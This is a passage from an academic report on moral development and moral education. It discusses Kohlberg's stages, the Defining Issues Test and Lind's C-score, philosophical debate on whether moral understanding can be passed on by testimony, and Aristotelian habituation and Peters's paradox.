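| 4. Social order | It fulfils the duties that hold society together | He took on a duty to her when he married, though he must accept his sentence |
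| 5. Social contract and rights | It respects rights that any good society would protect | Her right to live comes before property, and would even if she were a stranger |
| 6. Universal principles | Everyone involved could accept it, whichever of them they turned out to be | The druggist himself would want the drug taken if he might be the one dying |

Kohlberg called the first two stages preconventional because the child does not yet think as a member of society. Stages 3 and 4 are conventional. In the last two, which he called postconventional, people step back from their own society and ask what rules a society ought to have.

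Most children at stage 1 opposed the theft, and so did many people at stage 4. Both may say that stealing is against the law. If the interviewer presses them, the child can add only that thieves go to jail, while the adult explains that society would collapse if everyone broke the law for a good cause. Kohlberg was surely right that their reasoning differs greatly in structure even though they reach the same verdict. But finding the difference takes patient questioning, and a scorer must then decide which reasons are really the same.

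### Following the same boys for twenty years

Kohlberg's first results showed only that older boys tended to give higher-stage answers than younger ones. To find out whether individual boys moved through the stages in order, researchers had to interview the same boys repeatedly. The first two studies that did so, published in 1969 and 1973, produced some results that were hard to reconcile with the theory. Most of the teenagers stayed at the same stage or moved up one between interviews, but some may have skipped a stage and others went backwards. Some college students seemed to have returned to stage 2 because they had decided that morality was relative.

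Kohlberg blamed his scoring, which he thought relied too much on what the boys said and too little on how they reasoned. He and his colleagues wrote a stricter manual using the interviews of seven boys from the original group. They used it to score 51 others, whom they had interviewed every three or four years over two decades. Anne Colby, Kohlberg, John Gibbs and Marcus Lieberman published the results in 1983 as *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment*. None of the 51 skipped a stage, and Crain reports that only about 6 per cent showed signs of going backwards. Four other long-term studies had similar results, although in two of them up to 15 per cent went backwards.

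Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a chart of the 1983 data, shows reasoning at stages 1 and 2 declining sharply in early adolescence while stage 4 climbs steadily into young adulthood. Stage 3 rises and then falls. The fall is good evidence for Kohlberg's theory, since people who only added new kinds of reasons to their old ones would have no cause to rely less on stage 3.

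In the journal *Ethics in Progress* (2021), the German psychologist Georg Lind came close to saying that Kohlberg rewrote his test until it gave the answer he wanted. Lind pointed out that Kohlberg considered a scoring method valid only if it agreed with his assumptions of fixed order and unity. He also noted that the revised manual told scorers to count a lower-stage remark as higher if it formed part of a higher-stage idea, which would hide some regressions. The interviews with the 51 boys partly answer this criticism, because they played no part in writing the manual. The other long-term studies had similar results, which makes the finding harder to dismiss.

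Under the old scoring, stage 4 was the most common stage among the boys by age sixteen. Under the stricter manual, it became the most common only when they were in their twenties and thirties, and stage 5 appeared in their mid-twenties and stayed rare. Kohlberg and other researchers had not found people who reasoned consistently at stage 6, and he concluded that his dilemmas could not separate it from stage 5. He dropped it from the manual but kept it as a "theoretical stage".

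The evidence for unity is weaker than the evidence for order. Across nine dilemmas, the boys reasoned at their main stage about two-thirds of the time. Crain considers this fairly consistent, since some boys would have been between stages. But about a third of their reasoning was still at other stages, which is a lot if a stage is supposed to be a single way of thinking.

The psychologist James Rest tested whether later stages contain earlier ones by giving adolescents arguments from different stages. The adolescents understood the arguments below their own stage but disliked them, and preferred the highest-stage arguments they heard, even when they did not fully understand them. Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high-school students to sort typical statements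 by moral sophistication, and the rankings supported Kohlberg's order. But the students may just have ranked the statements by how abstract they sounded, which would not show that one stage contains another.

John Snarey tested the claim about cultures in 1985 by reviewing 45 studies from 27 countries. Stages 1 to 4 appeared almost everywhere, with few skips or reversals, but stage 5 was rare and did not appear in traditional village societies. In 2007, Gibbs and colleagues reviewed 75 studies from 23 countries that used a written questionnaire instead of Kohlberg's interview, and found broadly the same early sequence. Much of this research compared people of different ages rather than following the same people over time, so it is stronger evidence that people develop in a common direction than that they don't skip stages.

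### Producing, recognising and preferring an argument

In an interview, people get credit only for reasoning they can put into words. Rest thought this was one reason Kohlberg found so little postconventional thinking. In the early 1970s, Rest devised the Defining Issues Test as a "quick and dirty" alternative to the interview, according to *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000).

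The test follows each dilemma with twelve short items, such as whether a community ought to uphold its laws. The person rates how much each item matters to the decision, then ranks the four most important, which earn four, three, two and one points. Western Sydney University's *What is the P score?* defines the main score as the percentage of the available points that go to postconventional items. Six dilemmas give 60 points, so someone who gives 18 of them to such items scores 30. Rest deliberately kept the items fragmentary so that people who already think in the relevant way can complete the argument, while others find the item odd or simplistic.

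Level of education accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores, and students make large gains between starting and finishing college. The test may therefore measure schooling, although Rest and colleagues report that it predicts behaviour and opinions better than verbal ability alone does. It is less clear whether the test supports Kohlberg's order of stages. Davison, Robbins and Swanson (1978), in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgments*, found that scores on neighbouring stages were related much as Kohlberg would expect, except that some people gave stage 2 reasons too much weight. Hofmann, Miller and Epstein, in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, repeated the study with 234 people, including a more representative group of adults, and found no clear ordering.

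Lind wanted to test how people treat good arguments against their own opinion, since it is easy to appreciate a good argument that supports it. One of the two stories in his Moral Competence Test is about a doctor who ends a suffering woman's life. The person says whether the doctor was right, then rates twelve arguments from −4 to +4, with one for and one against from each stage. In the stage 6 pair, given in *Predicting Moral Judgment Competence from Developmental Building Blocks and Moral Emotions* (McDaniel, 2007), the argument for the doctor is that he had to follow his conscience, and the argument against him is that protecting life is everyone's highest obligation. Someone who judges arguments by their moral quality should rate these two about equally, whatever she thinks of the doctor.

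The result is the C-score, the percentage of the variation in a person's ratings that the stage of the arguments explains:

C = 100 × variation between stages ÷ total variation

Suppose Maria and Paul both think the doctor was right, and rate six arguments from a cut-down version of the test.

| | Stage 1, for | Stage 1, against | Stage 3, for | Stage 3, against | Stage 5, for | Stage 5, against |
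|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | −1 | −3 | +1 | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| Paul | +2 | −4 | +3 | −3 | +4 | −2 |

Each of them has an average rating of 0, so the total variation is the sum of the squared ratings. For Maria this is 1 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 22, and for Paul it is 4 + 16 + 9 + 9 + 16 + 4 = 58. The part that the stages explain is the same sum with each rating replaced by the person's average for that stage. Maria's averages are −2, 0 and +2, which gives 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 16. Paul's are −1, 0 and +1, which gives 4. Maria's C-score is therefore 100 × 16 ÷ 22, or about 73, and Paul's is 100 × 4 ÷ 58, or about 7.

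Both prefer higher-stage arguments on each side, but Paul likes the worst argument for his own opinion better than the best argument against it. The full test works the same way, with 24 ratings. According to McDaniel, a score below 10 counts as very low and one in the thirties as high, and Lind writes that group averages are rarely above 30.

One weakness of the formula is that Maria would still score 73 if she swapped her stage 1 and stage 5 ratings, so that she consistently preferred arguments about punishment. Lind replies that real people don't do this, because those with higher C-scores also prefer the higher stages more clearly. He adds that people can't raise their scores by trying to. But in two American samples, 772 people in all, higher C-scores went with more dogmatism and less democratic attitudes after researchers allowed for stage preferences. Faiciuc (2023) also found, in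 three studies, that a rival questionnaire may better reflect impartial concern for others. Lind calls what he measures moral competence, but it is at most one part of judging and acting well for moral reasons.

The three instruments test different abilities. At fifteen, Anna might pick "a promise gives the other person something to count on" from a list as the best reason for keeping a promise, yet be unable to think of it in an interview. She might also accept that reason when Tom breaks a promise to her but reject it when she wants to break one herself. In the same issue of *Ethics in Progress*, Roma Kriaučiūnienė and Lind describe 526 Lithuanian language students who strongly preferred stage 5 and 6 arguments. Most of them still had low or medium C-scores, and students in later years scored no higher than first-year students.

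### Are later stages better?

No instrument can show that a higher stage is morally better, because people can change in a regular order without improving. Kohlberg tried to show by argument that higher stages are better in "From Is to Ought" (1971), whose subtitle begins "How to Commit the Naturalistic Fallacy and Get Away with It". He used the term "naturalistic fallacy" for drawing a conclusion about what ought to be from facts about what is.

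Kohlberg took the purpose of moral judgement to be settling conflicts between people's claims in a way that each of them could accept in the others' place. By this standard, every stage below the top leaves some conflicts unsettled. By stage 3 reasoning, Heinz should be a good husband, but the druggist may be a good father who is saving for his children. At stage 4, people can settle the dispute by appeal to the law, but they have no answer when the law itself is unjust, as in Nazi Germany. At stage 5, they can criticise the law. Kohlberg thought that people move up because they run into these failures. The failures were also his philosophical grounds for calling later stages better, so his ranking did not rest on the order in which the stages appear.

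This argument avoids the crude fallacy, but it depends mostly on its opening assumption about what morality is for. A person who thinks morality is mainly about kindness, or obedience to God, has no reason to accept that assumption. Kohlberg also could not find the stage that fully meets the standard in his interviews, which is awkward for the argument.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas defended a more modest version in *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983). Kohlberg's ideal judge could imagine everyone's position alone, but Habermas held that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept its consequences in a free discussion. Heinz, his wife and the druggist would therefore have to talk. Habermas ordered the stages by how people deal with each other. At first they follow commands and trade favours, then they share norms, and finally they can question and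 argue about those norms. He also denied that psychology could prove the moral theory. It would count against the theory if people never developed in the direction it recommends, but if they do, that is only consistent with the theory. Kohlberg came to accept this weaker connection between psychology and moral theory.

Habermas's version is more plausible because it claims less. It still treats agreement among people who can argue as the test of morality, which disadvantages babies and anyone else who cannot take part.

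Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, criticized his standard in *In a Different Voice* (1982). She compared two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Jake said Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy thought he shouldn't steal it, but that his wife shouldn't die either. She said that if he went to prison, his wife might fall ill again with nobody to help her, so he and the druggist should talk and find another way. Amy scored about a stage below Jake on Kohlberg's scale. Gilligan argued that Amy had seen the problem as a relationship in trouble rather than a contest between rights, and that Kohlberg, who had built his theory on interviews with boys, had mistaken this for immaturity.

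Gilligan's claim about women's scores has not held up well. Rest and colleagues report that sex explains less than half of one per cent of the variation in scores on the Defining Issues Test, and that education is 250 times as powerful. But Gilligan's objection to the standard doesn't depend on how many girls answer like Amy. If attention to particular people is as mature as impartial justice, a single sequence of stages with justice at the top misrepresents moral development.

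Critics made a similar charge about culture. Kohlberg explained the absence of stage 5 in villages by saying that concern for people one knows works well in village life, so nothing challenges it. Scorers using the manual may also have missed mature reasoning of an unfamiliar kind. Snarey pointed to principles of communal equality in answers from Israeli kibbutzim. Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, concluded that the stage criteria hold across cultures but that the theory misses or misconstrues some important moral concepts. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Considerations of Kohlberg's Theory* adds that placing individual principles above tradition and law fits badly with collectivist values. This criticism weakens the findings on the order of the stages less than it weakens the claim that villagers reason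 less well than city people.

The charge of liberal bias is strongest against the Defining Issues Test, whose scores correlate with political attitudes at about 0.40 to 0.65. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*, Rest based the top of the scale on political scientists and philosophers, who scored highest and also tended to choose the same actions. When Nicholas Emler and colleagues (1983) asked conservative and moderate students to answer as a radical would, their scores rose. The students could evidently recognise postconventional arguments but had chosen others when answering for themselves. Rest and colleagues reply that some conservatives and libertarians are postconventional too, and that the scores help predict opinions even after accounting for political attitude. Still, a low score may reflect a person's politics as much as the limits of their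 thinking.

Rest and colleagues eventually replaced strict stages with three schemas, general patterns that people use to interpret a moral problem. People using the first consider what those involved stand to gain or lose. Those using the second uphold established rules and roles, and those using the third appeal to ideals that others can share and question. A person can use all three, and development consists of using the simpler ones less and the more complex ones more. This account fits the mixed answers that troubled Kohlberg, and it no longer requires a single principle at the highest level. Rest and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who sat on an American commission on research with human subjects. Its eleven members could agree about particular cases but not about the principles that justified their judgements.

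Rest and colleagues still hold that the third schema is morally better because it leaves obligations open to scrutiny. By that definition, a religious believer who thinks God's commands are not open to scrutiny counts as less developed, so the looser standard still depends on a disputed view of what morality is for. They also still believe that individuals construct basic ideas such as rights and duty for themselves. But this is harder to establish with overlapping schemas than with stages that replace one another in a fixed order. If people can have a way of thinking for years before they rely on it, they may have learned it from someone else.

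## Telling: whether moral understanding can be passed on by testimony

The simplest way to learn something from someone else is to take their word for it. Few people object to this for train times, but it seems more questionable for morality. For example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat, and has recently realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows is reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her.

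In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who forms a moral belief about eating meat because a friend tells her it is true. Eleanor is relying on moral testimony. Taking a friend's word for the time of the last train home would raise no concern, but many philosophers feel that Eleanor has skipped something she ought to have done herself. The puzzle is clearest if the friend is right, so suppose that she is.

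### Hills's argument

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives a short version of her explanation. Applied to Eleanor, it has four premises.

1. Eleanor can come to know that eating meat is wrong by taking her friend's word for it.
2. To understand why it is wrong, she needs a set of abilities.
3. People do not usually acquire abilities by hearing someone assert something.
4. Good character and morally worthy action require understanding.

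So Eleanor has gained some knowledge but still lacks what she needs to act well. Hills concludes that adults who can think about moral questions have strong reasons to do so for themselves.

Her definition of understanding is quite exact. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because farming makes animals suffer for a pleasure that people can do without. Eleanor understands why it is wrong if she believes both the verdict and the reason, and can in the right circumstances:

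- follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong
- explain it in her own words
- conclude from the animals' suffering that eating meat is wrong
- reach the right verdict about a similar case, such as buying a fur coat, from the facts of that case
- supply the reason when she hears only that eating meat is wrong
- supply the reason when she hears only that buying fur is wrong.

The two abilities that involve fur matter most for moral competence, because Eleanor might manage the other four by memorising a good explanation of why eating meat is wrong.

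The claim that testimony can give moral knowledge is fairly safe. "You should be kind" is an ordinary statement, and Hills sees no reason why one person could not learn it from another. She also thinks someone can know a moral verdict without grasping the reasons for it, since people can understand the statement "that remark was unkind" without being able to say why it is true. But some moral knowledge is a skill, such as knowing how to be kind without being patronising, and this is hard to learn by listening.

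Hills's list of abilities is more open to challenge. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. A man who has worked in a slaughterhouse for a year might understand what is wrong with it far better than Eleanor, yet be very bad at explaining it. This is a good reason not to make explanation the test of understanding. It is a weaker objection to the rest of Hills's argument, because the man can't give Eleanor what he learned that year just by telling her that slaughterhouses are wrong.

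### What is odd about Eleanor

Paulina Sliwa had earlier questioned whether moral testimony poses any special problem (*In defense of moral testimony*, 2012). She points out that people rely on each other's moral judgement all the time. A couple planning their wedding ask a friend whether it would be fair to seek more money from the richer set of parents. A girl whose friends are playing pranks on a new classmate asks someone she trusts whether the pranks have become bullying. The couple have good reason to ask because their own interests may bias them, and the girl does because she may know someone who is better at recognising bullying, much as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

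Hills would call these cases advice. In her view, people who take advice weigh what they hear, while people who rely on testimony simply believe it. Sliwa replies that perhaps the couple should not think it over, because they might talk themselves into asking for the money after all. She seems right, so relying on another person's judgement is sometimes the more responsible choice.

Sliwa therefore offers other explanations for what is odd in the philosophers' examples. In one of her own, Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save her. Sam is alarming because he doesn't already know the answer, but since he doesn't, he should ask. In other cases, people ask so that they can blame someone else later. Eleanor's case differs from both because thoughtful people disagree about eating meat, and another reliable friend might have led her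 to the opposite belief. She is like the owner of a disputed Monet who trusts whichever expert she meets first.

This explains why Eleanor should hesitate to trust her friend, but not why her friend's answer would leave her unable to settle related questions herself. If the controversy ended and everyone who had considered the matter agreed, Eleanor could safely trust her friend. But she still wouldn't know whether she may eat mussels, wear leather, or finish a sausage that would otherwise go in the bin, and she would have to ring her friend each time. Hills's account explains this, but Sliwa's diagnosis of the case does not, even if Eleanor did nothing wrong by asking.

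In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009) and a later article, Sarah McGrath pointed out that the puzzle also raises a problem for moral realism, the view that moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks of them. If there are such facts and some are hard to discover, some people should be better placed than others to discover them. Deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer. It does seem stranger, so realists have to explain why.

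McGrath's point challenges realism but does not refute it. She suggested part of an answer herself, which is that Eleanor has to use her own moral judgement to check whether someone is a moral expert, because she has no independent access to the right answers. Sliwa objects that Eleanor has no independent check on her own judgement either, so this can't be a reason to prefer it to her friend's. Nor can she check other people's eyesight without trusting her own senses. These are good objections to a ban on moral testimony, but McGrath still has a point about experts. Anyone can compare a weather forecast with the next day's weather, but Eleanor has no comparable way to check whether her friend was right.

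*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes a simpler explanation, that deferring about morality is suspicious in the same way as deferring to someone no better placed than oneself. If so, the suspicion should fade when Eleanor has grounds to think her friend is better placed, as it does in Sliwa's cases of advice. On any of these explanations, the oddness concerns when one adult should rely on another and does not show that people can't learn moral truths by testimony. Even *Moral testimony pessimism*, which defends the view that such reliance is regrettable, claims only that something about it is bad, not that it is bad overall.

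### Acting on someone else's word

Hills's premise about good character draws on Kant's example of two shopkeepers who both give the right change. One acts from duty and the other from self-interest, and only the dutiful shopkeeper's action has moral worth. Hills adds a third shopkeeper, who gives the right change because someone told him it was right. Much like Eleanor when she orders the lentils, he may mean well, but he is not responding to what makes the action right.

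Sliwa answers that asking can be morally worthy. If Eleanor wants to do the right thing and reasonably believes that her friend is a better judge, she would deserve blame for not asking. She may still deserve less than full credit for choosing lentils, but she was ignorant before she asked, and not asking would have left her ignorant. In *Guided by Voices* (2021), Eric Wiland argued that an adviser and the person who takes her advice can form a "we". If that is right, perhaps Eleanor and her friend can act together for the right reason even though only her friend understands it. But Eleanor would be no better at judging the next case on her own, which is what matters for her competence.

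Another objection to moral testimony is Robert Howell's argument that virtue requires a person's beliefs, feelings and motives to fit together. Eleanor might know that eating meat is wrong and still feel nothing but hunger when she smells bacon. Hills thinks this is a poor reason to refuse testimony, because the belief could be a first step, and the feelings could come later.

According to that reply, telling is useful at the start of moral learning. Hills also accepts that children may trust moral testimony, so Anna does nothing wrong by believing her father about promises. She allows that some adults should trust it too. Karen Jones described a man called Peter who sincerely opposes sexism but can recognise only blatant examples. When the women he knows tell him that someone is sexist, he should believe them even if he can't see why.

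With these allowances, the argument supports a weaker conclusion than Hills originally drew. It may be a mistake for Eleanor to stop at her friend's verdict, but accepting it does not prevent her from looking for the reason later. Doing so may even help, because she then has a correct answer to explain.

### Verdicts, reasons and questions

Eleanor's friend only asserted that eating meat is wrong. She could also have given a reason, that the animals suffer terribly and people can eat well without meat. Or she could have helped Eleanor work out the reason for herself. She might ask why Eleanor would never kick a dog, and Eleanor might answer that it would hurt the dog for nothing. Her friend could then ask what a pig goes through before it becomes bacon, and whether liking the taste is a much better excuse.

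Hills's argument is strong when testimony conveys only a verdict. If Eleanor hears only that eating meat is wrong, she has learned no reason that she could apply to leather or mussels. She might find the reason herself, but then her understanding would come from her own thinking.

It is harder to say what the argument shows about testimony that gives reasons. In Sliwa's later view, as Boyd (2020) presents it in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, a person who understands why eating meat is wrong simply knows more than a person who knows only that it is wrong. Her additional knowledge includes the reasons, which she can tell other people. The philosopher Tobias Steinig would not call this testimony. According to Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, he regards passing on reasons as argument when it goes both ways and as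 instruction when it goes mostly one way. Jones and Schroeter think testimony about reasons is an important test. If relying on others still seems worse in morality than elsewhere when they give their reasons, testimony probably does play a different role in morality.

Andreas Mogensen gave an example in which it still seems worse. Danielle's friend tells her that a war is unjust and why, and Danielle trusts her on both points. Danielle now has a reason, but she seems just as dependent on her friend as before. Eleanor could likewise accept "because animals suffer" on trust and have two borrowed beliefs instead of one. To find out whether she understands more than that, her friend would need to ask her about fur, or about an animal that lived well and died painlessly. Eleanor hears the same sentence whether or not she gains understanding from it, so nobody can settle in general whether stating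 a reason passes on understanding.

The argument offers little objection to leading Eleanor to see the reason. When she answers her friend's questions, she practises drawing conclusions from reasons and comparing similar cases, which are both on Hills's list of abilities. Hills thinks people develop understanding through practice, and she welcomes talking moral problems through. *Moral testimony: transmission versus propagation* (Hills 2019) distinguishes teaching that gives second-hand knowledge, which Hills calls transmission, from teaching that gives first-hand knowledge, which she calls propagation. Her "transmission" covers only learning from testimony, so it is narrower than the transmission that this report contrasts with construction.

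Asking questions can fail too. Eleanor may guess the conclusion her friend has in mind and agree to please her, in which case she has still only accepted a verdict.

### What a prepared hearer already has

In *Testifying Understanding*, the philosopher Kenneth Boyd (2017) thinks that telling can do more than Hills allows. He accepts that nobody can grasp a reason on another person's behalf. But the same is true of forming a belief, and people still gain knowledge by testimony. The hearer only has to make sense of the words and trust the speaker. Boyd argues that when something is easy for a particular hearer, making sense of the words is also enough for her to "slot in" the new information, grasping how it connects with what she already understands.

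In one of Boyd's examples, a boxer who has fought right-handers for years hears that beating a left-hander is just the same, except that you counter the left hand. She may understand at once what to do, while a beginner given the same advice still has a lot to learn. Boyd concludes that if someone can't gain a piece of understanding from testimony, the obstacle is how difficult it is for her, not the nature of understanding.

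Boyd later applied this to morality. In one case, Sascha believes that it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures, and he grasps why. He orders cuttlefish at a restaurant, and his sister tells him, "You shouldn't eat cuttlefish, they're really smart." In another case, Sarah understands that hitting her sister is wrong because it hurts her, but she has not thought about her brother. Her mother tells her that hitting him is just as wrong. Boyd says that both hearers gain moral understanding from what they are told. He calls such testimony cooperative because the hearer's earlier thinking and the speaker's word together justify the new belief.

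Both cases are believable, but it is doubtful that a moral reason passes from one person to another in either. Sascha lacked a fact about cuttlefish, and he would have reached the same conclusion if he had read it in a biology book. Boyd replies, correctly, that Sascha's sister also made a moral claim, but Sascha hardly needed it.

In Sarah's case, Boyd needs to show that her mother's word supports her understanding and did not merely prompt it. He says that if Sarah stopped trusting her mother, she would give up the belief and with it the understanding. He contrasts her with a logic student whose teacher suggests a way to prove a theorem. Once the student has the proof, she would keep her understanding even if she stopped trusting the teacher. But a child who really sees that hitting hurts her brother as it hurts her sister should be like the logic student. If her belief collapses when she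 stops trusting her mother, that suggests she was still taking her mother's word for it.

The exchange shows how much the hearer must already understand and care about. Before her friend can tell her anything useful about pigs, Eleanor must know what suffering is, care about it in at least some animals, and see that a small pleasure does not justify it. Otherwise, "because animals suffer" would be a fact about farming that gave her no reason to change her dinner. Boyd's own definition requires the hearer to already grasp a related moral claim and the reasons for it.

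This concedes part of the constructionist's case, since the speaker cannot supply everything the hearer needs to understand. But slotting in is only assimilation, in Piaget's sense, because Eleanor fits pigs into a way of thinking that she already applies to dogs. The constructionist's main claim was about accommodation, where the way of thinking has to change. Boyd's examples leave open whether telling can bring about such a change, and he allows that testimony may provide only the groundwork when something is difficult for the hearer. A patient teacher might still take Eleanor a long way in steps small enough for her to follow.

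If people can gain moral understanding by testimony only when they already have some, their first understanding must come from somewhere else. Children may construct it, as Piaget thought, or be born with it. It could also come from other people without anyone putting it into words, as when a child learns to care about an animal by feeding it every morning under her parents' guidance.

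## Training and habit: whether practice under guidance can lead to judgement of one's own

Ruth's parents give her a rabbit for her sixth birthday, on condition that she feeds it every morning before school. At first she goes out only when they remind her, and she grumbles if it is raining. A year later she goes without a reminder, and on a hot day she notices that the rabbit has knocked over its water bowl and runs to fill it. She has come to care about the rabbit by looking after it, without anyone giving her an argument about animals.

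Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues of character in much this way. In Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he wrote that people become just by doing just actions and brave by doing brave ones, as they become builders by building and harpists by playing the harp. He thought nature gives people only the capacity for virtue, and practice develops it. He argued that virtue itself is not inborn, because training can't change what something does by nature. A stone will not learn to rise however often one throws it into the air. But people also become bad builders by building, so learners need someone to guide them. Habituation means coming to feel and act well by repeatedly acting well under guidance.

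On Aristotle's view, Ruth can do what a kind person would do before she is kind, just as someone can write a word correctly by luck or from dictation without knowing how to spell. This answers the objection that she must already be kind in order to become kind by acting kindly. To act as a kind person would, she must also know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake, and act from a settled character. Her feeding in the first weeks is therefore only moral performance, but Aristotle claims that enough of it, under good guidance, leads to competence.

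Aristotle thought the pleasure a learner took in acting well was a sign of how far she had progressed. Someone who resists a temptation but feels cheated is not temperate, because a temperate person is glad to resist it. Vigani points out in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education* that the same outward behaviour can come from different states of character. So for Aristotle, a virtue is more than a habit, although it results from one.

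### Learning that an act is good before learning why

It is easier to see how practice could train Ruth's behaviour than how it could teach her anything. *Aristotle on learning to be good* (Burnyeat, 1980) gives an influential answer. It distinguishes knowing that an act is noble or just ("the that") from understanding why ("the because"). Parents tell a child that it is just to share her belongings, and at first she takes this on trust. By sharing, and coming to enjoy it, she discovers that what they told her is true. She still can't explain why sharing is just, but when she says she has learned that it is, she means it in a way that someone who has only been told so cannot.

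Burnyeat therefore describes a state between accepting a verdict and understanding the reasons for it. Eleanor, who believed her friend about eating meat, may still have wanted bacon as much as before. Ruth's feelings have changed, and she has picked up a general attitude from many particular mornings without learning a rule. She would probably fail most of Hills's tests of moral understanding, since she could not explain why neglecting an animal is wrong. Aristotle meant his lectures for people who had reached this state, and thought the lectures would do little for anyone else.

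The role of pleasure is the weak point in this account. Howard Curzer objects in *To Become Good* that virtuous acts are not typically pleasant for learners, or even for virtuous people. He thinks Aristotle's learners progress mainly through pain. They first internalise punishment, and later learn through shame which acts are right. Vigani replies that punishment and shame work differently. A child who fears punishment wants to avoid something that other people will do to her, whereas a child who feels shame has fallen short of what she expects of herself. If her parents have set an example, she can also take pride in behaving as they do. Children need no threats to start imitating the adults they love, and they can feel shame by about the age of three.

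Curzer is surely right about feeding a rabbit in the rain, and Vigani's distinction explains why doing it from shame might still be progress. But neither enjoyment nor shame shows by itself what Ruth has learned. She may enjoy the rabbit's company, or her mother's approval, more than being kind. She may be ashamed of neglecting the rabbit, or only of being found out. Practice teaches her something moral only if her feelings come to be about the rabbit's welfare, and her parents can't easily tell from watching her fill the bowl whether that has happened.

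### Peters's paradox

The British philosopher of education R. S. Peters worried that training of this kind might prevent the judgement it was meant to produce. In a 1963 paper, he wrote that children have to "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". His problem is clearest when stated as four claims that cannot all be true.

1. A morally mature person acts on reasons that she understands and can question.
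2. Small children cannot do this, so adults have to start by training them in good habits.
3. A person whose upbringing started with such habits will go on acting from habit, not from reasons.
4. Some people become morally mature.

If the first three claims are true, nobody with an ordinary childhood ever matures, which contradicts the fourth. Harðarson (2021), in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection*, notes that Peters's problem is not strictly a logical paradox. One need not accept the third claim, and Peters did not. But rejecting it does not explain how habit turns into judgement. The philosopher Kristján Kristjánsson complains that moral educators have added little to Aristotle's scanty account of this.

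One explanation is that good habits contain judgement from the start. Vigani illustrates this with how children learn to say "please" and "thank you". Parents first set an example, then correct the child, then ask "What do you say?", and eventually only raise an eyebrow. As the prompts get vaguer, the child has to work out more for herself. Habits can also train attention. Expert cricket batters can tell from a bowler's stride and release roughly where the ball will bounce, while novices learn little from the same movements. Similarly, Ruth has learned to see an overturned bowl as something that matters.

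This account explains well how children learn to notice what is morally relevant, and it shows that habits need not be mindless. It does less to show that a child could come to question her training. The batter can tell whether she was right when the ball bounces, whatever her coach thinks, but a child learning manners relies mostly on her parents' reactions. If they teach her to thank important guests and ignore the cleaner, their disapproval will train her attention just as effectively.

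Aristotle compares the learner's soul to ground that has to be ready before it can nourish seed. Curzer takes him to mean that habits come first and arguments later, in separate phases. Vigani objects that Aristotle expected habituation to continue into adulthood, so the phases must overlap. The comparison also doesn't show which habits prepare a child for argument, and some surely make her less willing to listen.

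Harðarson finds a better candidate in John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. Locke thought that whatever makes people most uneasy at the moment determines what they choose, which is why a drunkard who knows that drink is ruining him still goes to the tavern. But people can put off acting on a desire while they examine it, and this may create a new and stronger uneasiness. Locke believed that people acquire this ability by practice, and that a child who never learns to submit her will to other people's reason is unlikely to submit it to her own when she is older.

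Locke therefore identifies a habit, stopping before acting, that makes later judgement possible. If Ruth has this habit, she can use the pause for purposes her parents never intended. But Locke relied heavily on children's love of praise and fear of disgrace, so she may use it only to ask what people will think. Harðarson accepts that some people never move beyond this concern with others' opinions. Locke also recommended reasoning with children almost as soon as they can talk, so there is hardly any first phase in which they are trained without reasons.

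The South African philosopher John McDowell rejected the separation between habit and reason. In *Mind and World* (1994), he used Aristotle's ethics to explain what he called second nature, the capacities that people acquire through upbringing and then exercise naturally. Children become able to recognise reasons by learning to talk, rather than learning the sounds of a language first and discovering later that words can give reasons. McDowell thought moral upbringing similarly enables a child to see reasons that already existed. Once she can see some of them, she can use them to criticise other parts of what she learned.

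Most moral criticism probably works that way. If Ruth later decides that her parents should not keep a rabbit alone in a small hutch, she will be drawing on the concern for animals that they taught her. But McDowell describes the result better than the steps that lead to it, and his account does not guarantee that an upbringing will teach a child to notice the right things. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery even though his upbringing was excellent by his own standards.

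Julia Annas argues in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011) that virtue is like a skill, in which practice leads to judgement, rather than a routine. Someone who drives the same way to work every day does it more and more automatically, and may drive there by mistake on a Saturday. A pianist who has practised for years doesn't think about each finger either, but she still listens to what she is playing and adapts it. Annas attributes this difference to how people learn a skill. The learner has to understand what her teacher is doing instead of just copying it, and want to do it for herself and to improve.

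On this account, the third claim is true of routine but false of practice by someone who wants to get better. Parents can look for signs of this wish, such as whether Ruth asks why rabbits need hay or tries to make the hutch more comfortable. But part of the problem remains, because the wish to improve also needs explaining. Annas's comparison is also weakened by the fact that pianists can hear their own wrong notes, while unkind people often can't tell that they are being unkind. Still, this is the most useful of these replies, because it predicts that two children with the same amount of practice will differ in what they can do with it. Peters regarded the question as ultimately one for developmental psychology.

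### How far honesty carries over

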